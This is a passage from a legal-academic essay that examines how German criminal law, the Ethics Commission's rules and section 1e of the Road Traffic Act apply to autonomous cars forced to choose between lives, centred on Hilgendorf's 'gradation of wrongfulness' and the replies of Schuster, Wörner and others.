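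The commission had also drawn Kirchmair's main distinction six years before he did. Its Rule 8 states that a genuine choice between one life and another depends on the specific situation, including the unpredictable behaviour of the people involved, so such choices cannot be clearly standardised, or programmed in a way that is beyond ethical doubt. A human driver who kills one person to save others acts unlawfully but not necessarily culpably. According to the rule, courts make such judgments in retrospect, taking special circumstances into account, and these judgments cannot readily be turned into general rules made in advance, or into software. Kirchmair reads this as a warning against using the criminal lawyers' cases as direct models.

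The commission also worried about who makes the decision. It described a car on a hillside road with several children playing ahead. A driver could choose to go over the cliff and die, or to risk killing the children. In a fully automated car, a programmer or a self-learning machine would make that choice for him. The commission objected that even an ethically correct choice would be somebody else's decision about the driver's own life.

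Hilgendorf chaired the working group on such situations, yet his chapter of the same year proposes rules for programming choices between lives, which is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of Rule 8. His remarks on responsibility contain an answer. A car that can no longer stop will hit somebody whether or not its makers have settled the ethics, and if they leave the outcome to chance, they are responsible for that choice. Rule 8 gives engineers a good reason not to copy a court's verdict on a driver into their software, but they still have to decide what the car will do.

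## The rule for cars that Hilgendorf draws from the old cases

Hilgendorf's own answer is a "gradation of wrongfulness" (*Abstufung im Unrecht*). Killing an innocent person remains unlawful, however many others it saves. But killing fewer people is a lesser wrong, and if innocent people will die whatever happens, the law can require the course that kills the fewest.

In *Autonomes Fahren im Dilemma*, Hilgendorf starts from the principle of the lesser evil, which German law applies to emergencies in general. Anyone who cannot avoid harming one of two interests must keep the damage as small as possible. When lives are at stake on both sides, the ban on offsetting lives makes either course the car could take unlawful. Hilgendorf argues that the ban itself gives a reason to prefer one of them. It rests on each individual's supreme rank, and a lawyer who sees no difference between one death and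 three treats two individuals as if they did not matter. The principle of the lesser evil therefore still applies, even though both courses are unlawful.

To show how hard this is to reject, Hilgendorf imagines a developer who hates people and writes a crash algorithm that always kills as many as possible. In another version, the algorithm kills as few people as possible south of the river Main and as many as possible north of it. He calls this version "Bavaria-friendly" and thinks it should give pause to even the most stubborn opponents of counting lives.

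The misanthrope is a better example than the Main algorithm. Hilgendorf concedes in a footnote that people seem to object to the Main algorithm largely because it treats northerners and southerners unequally, and one could object to that without caring about the totals. The misanthrope's program treats everyone alike. Part of the objection to it may be to his malice, but the program would be no better if he had written it by mistake.

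Hilgendorf also points out that the number of lives at risk already matters in German law. If the police can carry out a necessary operation in two equally effective ways, one endangering a single bystander and the other endangering five, they must choose the first. He sees no reason why this should change if the bystanders were almost certain to die. This supports a duty to choose the less deadly option, but it doesn't show that an act can be both required and unlawful, since the police act lawfully if they choose the less dangerous way.

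Hilgendorf says the captain of the crashing airliner has a legal duty, and not just a moral one, to spare the crowded district, yet killing the few people in open country remains a wrong. He accepts this oddity so that the victim keeps a right of defence. Schuster rejects such a result as a "norm trap", because the law cannot forbid every option to someone who has to do something. He mentions the disaster at the 2010 Love Parade, a music festival, where the crowd could push a person forward so that he had to tread on one of two fallen people. Schuster would not call that an unlawful attack, though he leaves open whether the person underneath has to put up with it.

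### People who were already in danger

The rule applies fully only within a community of danger, where all the possible victims were equally at risk before the decision. In Hilgendorf's example, three children, A, B and C, jump out in front of a car in a narrow street. The car cannot stop or miss all of them. If it drives straight on, its right wing hits A and B and its left wing hits C. It can also steer right and hit only A and B, or steer left and hit only C. Hilgendorf says it must steer left, provided the likelihood and severity of injury are the same for each child.

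Hilgendorf rejects driving straight on in the name of fate or God's will, and also any choice based on age, sex or skin colour. He finds a random generator unconvincing but perhaps defensible. It might result in the death of all three children, and somebody would have to explain that to the parents. Letting drivers set the car's preferences in advance would only pass the problem on to them. The example is fairly easy, however, because C would also die if the car drove straight on, so steering left kills nobody who would otherwise have survived.

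Hilgendorf's starting example is harder. Swerving to avoid three injured people in the road would kill only D, who is at the roadside, but Hilgendorf wants the car to carry straight on. Before any swerve, the car threatens only the three people in its path. Swerving would redistribute the chances of survival at the expense of D, who was safe, and he considers this incompatible with the individual's place at the centre of the law.

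Hilgendorf regards driving straight on as active killing, so he cannot defend this limit by saying that the car merely fails to rescue the three. The equal rank of lives does not protect D either. The only argument left is the old one based on the workers' secured position.

In a footnote, Hilgendorf tentatively compares D's case to that of the fat man on the footbridge. The comparison is doubtful, because the fat man's body is used to stop the trolley and D's body serves no such purpose. D is more like the lone person on the side track, whom most German respondents in the survey Reichel reports would sacrifice. Hilgendorf admits that social morality is not entirely clear on the point.

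Hilgendorf does not apply his rule to Welzel's station, but it implies that a machine controlling the points there should not move them, and the freight car would then run into the full train. The machine would let more people die than a human official who moved the points, and most German lawyers are ready to excuse that official.

The airliner case fits the limit less well. If the aircraft is already heading for the crowded district, the people in the open country are as safe as D, so by that limit the captain should not turn towards them. Hilgendorf addresses this in another footnote, where he writes that one can generally speak of a "normatively equal" danger while the aircraft is still far from any possible point of impact. He adds that a community of danger does not require everyone to be in acute danger already, so long as the danger was in principle the same for all.

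This explains the captain's duty but weakens the protection for D, because Hilgendorf doesn't say how far away is far enough. A car might detect the three injured people from a long way off, when it can still take several courses. One possible answer is that a freight car on rails has a settled path, and a car on a road usually does too, but a crippled aircraft doesn't. That seems the most sensible reading, and it protects Welzel's workers. But it makes the captain's duty depend on where the aircraft was already heading, and Hilgendorf states the duty without that condition.

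### Before anyone is in danger

Schuster objects that nobody holds a secured position when the engineer writes the code, which makes the difficulty worse. If distance makes the danger equal for everyone beneath an aircraft, the months between programming and accident seem to make it equal for A, B, C and D too. The limit would then disappear, and the car should hit D.

Since programming is always an act, Schuster says the programmer faces a conflict between several prohibitions. Some lawyers deny that such conflicts can exist, citing the eighteenth-century philosopher Christian Wolff, who held that prohibitory laws never collide. A person can normally obey them all by doing nothing. The man in the crowd cannot, but Schuster admits that the programmer can, by refusing to work on crash algorithms. He replies that refusing would gain nothing, since about 3,000 people would still die on German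 roads every year. That is a good reason to want the software, but it does not show that the programmer had no lawful alternative.

His other argument, like the commission's comparison with vaccination, starts from risk. A program that lowers the risk for each person creates no danger that the law disapproves of, so the law might not attribute an eventual death to the programmer. Schuster calls this approach conceivable but goes no further. The argument works only if the risk falls for everyone, and a person who mostly walks alone may gain little or nothing from an algorithm that favours groups.

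Wörner answers that programmers are not above the law just because they don't know the victims' names. Only the legislature could permit such a sacrifice, and its attempt to do so for hijacked airliners failed. This is a strong reply because parliament also passed the airliner statute before anyone knew who would be on board, and its supporters could have said that it lowered the average citizen's risk.

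Hilgendorf can answer similarly. He compares the victims' positions when the system decides, not when the engineer writes the code, and D is safe at that moment. This answer protects his limit against Schuster only if he gives up the idea that distance alone makes danger equal.

### What the makers answer for

Wörner applies Welzel's result to the programmer. In her example, five young people run into the road, and the car can avoid them only by veering right and killing a mother and child. A programmer who includes the command to veer has no justification, and he has no excuse either because he faces no emergency. She therefore calls him "Weichensteller 4.0", the switchman 4.0. A lawful program would let the car drive into the five, a result she admits is hardly satisfying.

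She denies that the prohibitions conflict, since the programmer can obey them all by leaving the command out. But a car without that command still has to go somewhere. Schuster points out that on a bend the meaning of "straight ahead" is unclear, since the car could follow the lane or continue under its own momentum into a field.

Wörner and Hilgendorf would both keep the car away from the bystander, but Wörner misdescribes Hilgendorf's position when she places him among those who lean towards justifying the programmer. He denies that the manufacturer did anything wrong by building the car, but he does not deny that the collision is unlawful.

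For this he relies on permitted risk (*erlaubtes Risiko*), the idea that the law tolerates some dangerous activities because their benefits clearly outweigh the harm. Seat belts and airbags occasionally kill people, but manufacturers are not negligent if they make them as safe as current technology allows. Hilgendorf treats collision-avoidance systems the same way. Manufacturers must do everything technically possible and reasonable to limit the harm, and must keep monitoring and improving the systems after sale. He adds a condition from Karl Binding, a criminal lawyer who wrote about permitted risk a century ago, that the law permits a risk only as far as it is necessary. The gradation of wrongfulness thus becomes a standard of care, under which a manufacturer whose car kills all three children when it could have killed one has taken more risk than the law permits.

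The criminal lawyer Armin Engländer objects that permitted risk covers only harm that a person could not have prevented in the individual case without giving up the activity. Different programming would easily have prevented this harm. Hilgendorf replies that Engländer is discussing the car's user, who cannot reprogram anything, and that Engländer later allows manufacturers to rely on permitted risk under certain conditions. This is a fair reply about the user, but the objection still has force against the maker, because an engineer decides that the car will steer towards C, while no engineer decides whom an airbag will kill. For Wörner, permitted risk can cover a correctly programmed car that wrongly detects a dilemma, but not the programmed choice itself.

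The comparison with airbags also depends on Hilgendorf's claim that makers do not intend to injure anyone, because he uses permitted risk only to rule out negligence. Even Schuster, who wants to protect the industry, finds it hard to deny that a developer who writes an algorithm for fatal crashes knowingly accepts some deaths. In German law such acceptance can amount to intent. Schuster's argument is more convincing, because a developer can intend deaths without knowing who will die, as can someone who leaves a bomb in a public square.

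Mitsch also accepts permitted risk, but asks why nobody discusses whether the programmer has already committed attempted homicide by writing the software. He adds that section 34 fits the programmer badly, because there is no present danger while the programmer is working, and the programmer's work creates the danger for whoever the car later steers towards. This supports Hilgendorf's decision to judge the maker separately from the collision, though it does not settle whether permitted risk is the right test.

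Calling the collision unlawful also helps the victim of a driverless car less than it helps the people under the airliner. Hilgendorf notes that self-defence will usually be unavailable, because no human being is attacking, so the victim must rely on section 34. That section would allow a pedestrian to wreck an empty car to save himself, but it would not justify killing a passenger, even if that were the only way to stop the car.

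Hilgendorf says that a car heading for people lying in the road need not sacrifice its passengers by driving into a concrete pillar, even if fewer people would die that way. He decides differently when the car is heading for a broken-down lorry full of explosives and the blast would kill the car's driver as well as the three people in the lorry. Because all four form a community of danger, the car must try to swerve even at grave risk to the driver. Outside such a community, he writes, makers may program the car to protect its passengers under all circumstances. Taken literally, that would allow the car to swerve into a bystander to save them, which he himself forbids. Wörner says more clearly that people who choose such a car accept that it may not injure uninvolved people for their sake.

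### Rule 9 and the Road Traffic Act

The Ethics Commission addressed the number of victims in Rule 9 of its report, published by the BMVI. The rule strictly forbids any distinction between victims by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but adds that general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries "may be justifiable" (*kann vertretbar sein*). Under the rule, those who help create the risks of mobility may not sacrifice people who do not.

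The sentences on numbers look contradictory, but Hilgendorf's theory is one way to reconcile them. On his reading, the ban on offsetting means that saving several people never makes a killing lawful, while the permission to reduce injuries applies to people who are already in danger together. The last sentence would then protect D. The commission did not fully agree on this reading. It thought choosing the course with the fewest deaths could be reasonable when several lives were already under immediate threat, but its members reached no consensus and recommended further study. Hilgendorf's rule for the three children goes further than the commission he served on did.

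Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, which parliament added in 2021, requires autonomous cars to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm, with human life as the highest priority. If the car cannot avoid endangering one life or another, the system may not weigh them by personal characteristics. This rules out Schuster's suggestion that Germans might want to give children a preferred position. It is less clear whether the section also rules out his proposal to count it against people if they caused the danger, for example by running drunk across the road, because that concerns their conduct.

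Section 1e does not mention the number of victims. A number is not a personal characteristic, so the ban on weighting such characteristics does not prevent a manufacturer from programming the car to hit C instead of A and B. The duty to reduce harm gives some support for this choice, but it could also support steering into D to save three people. The section does not distinguish between people already in danger and people who were safe, so Hilgendorf's limit has to come from the constitution and the criminal law of necessity.
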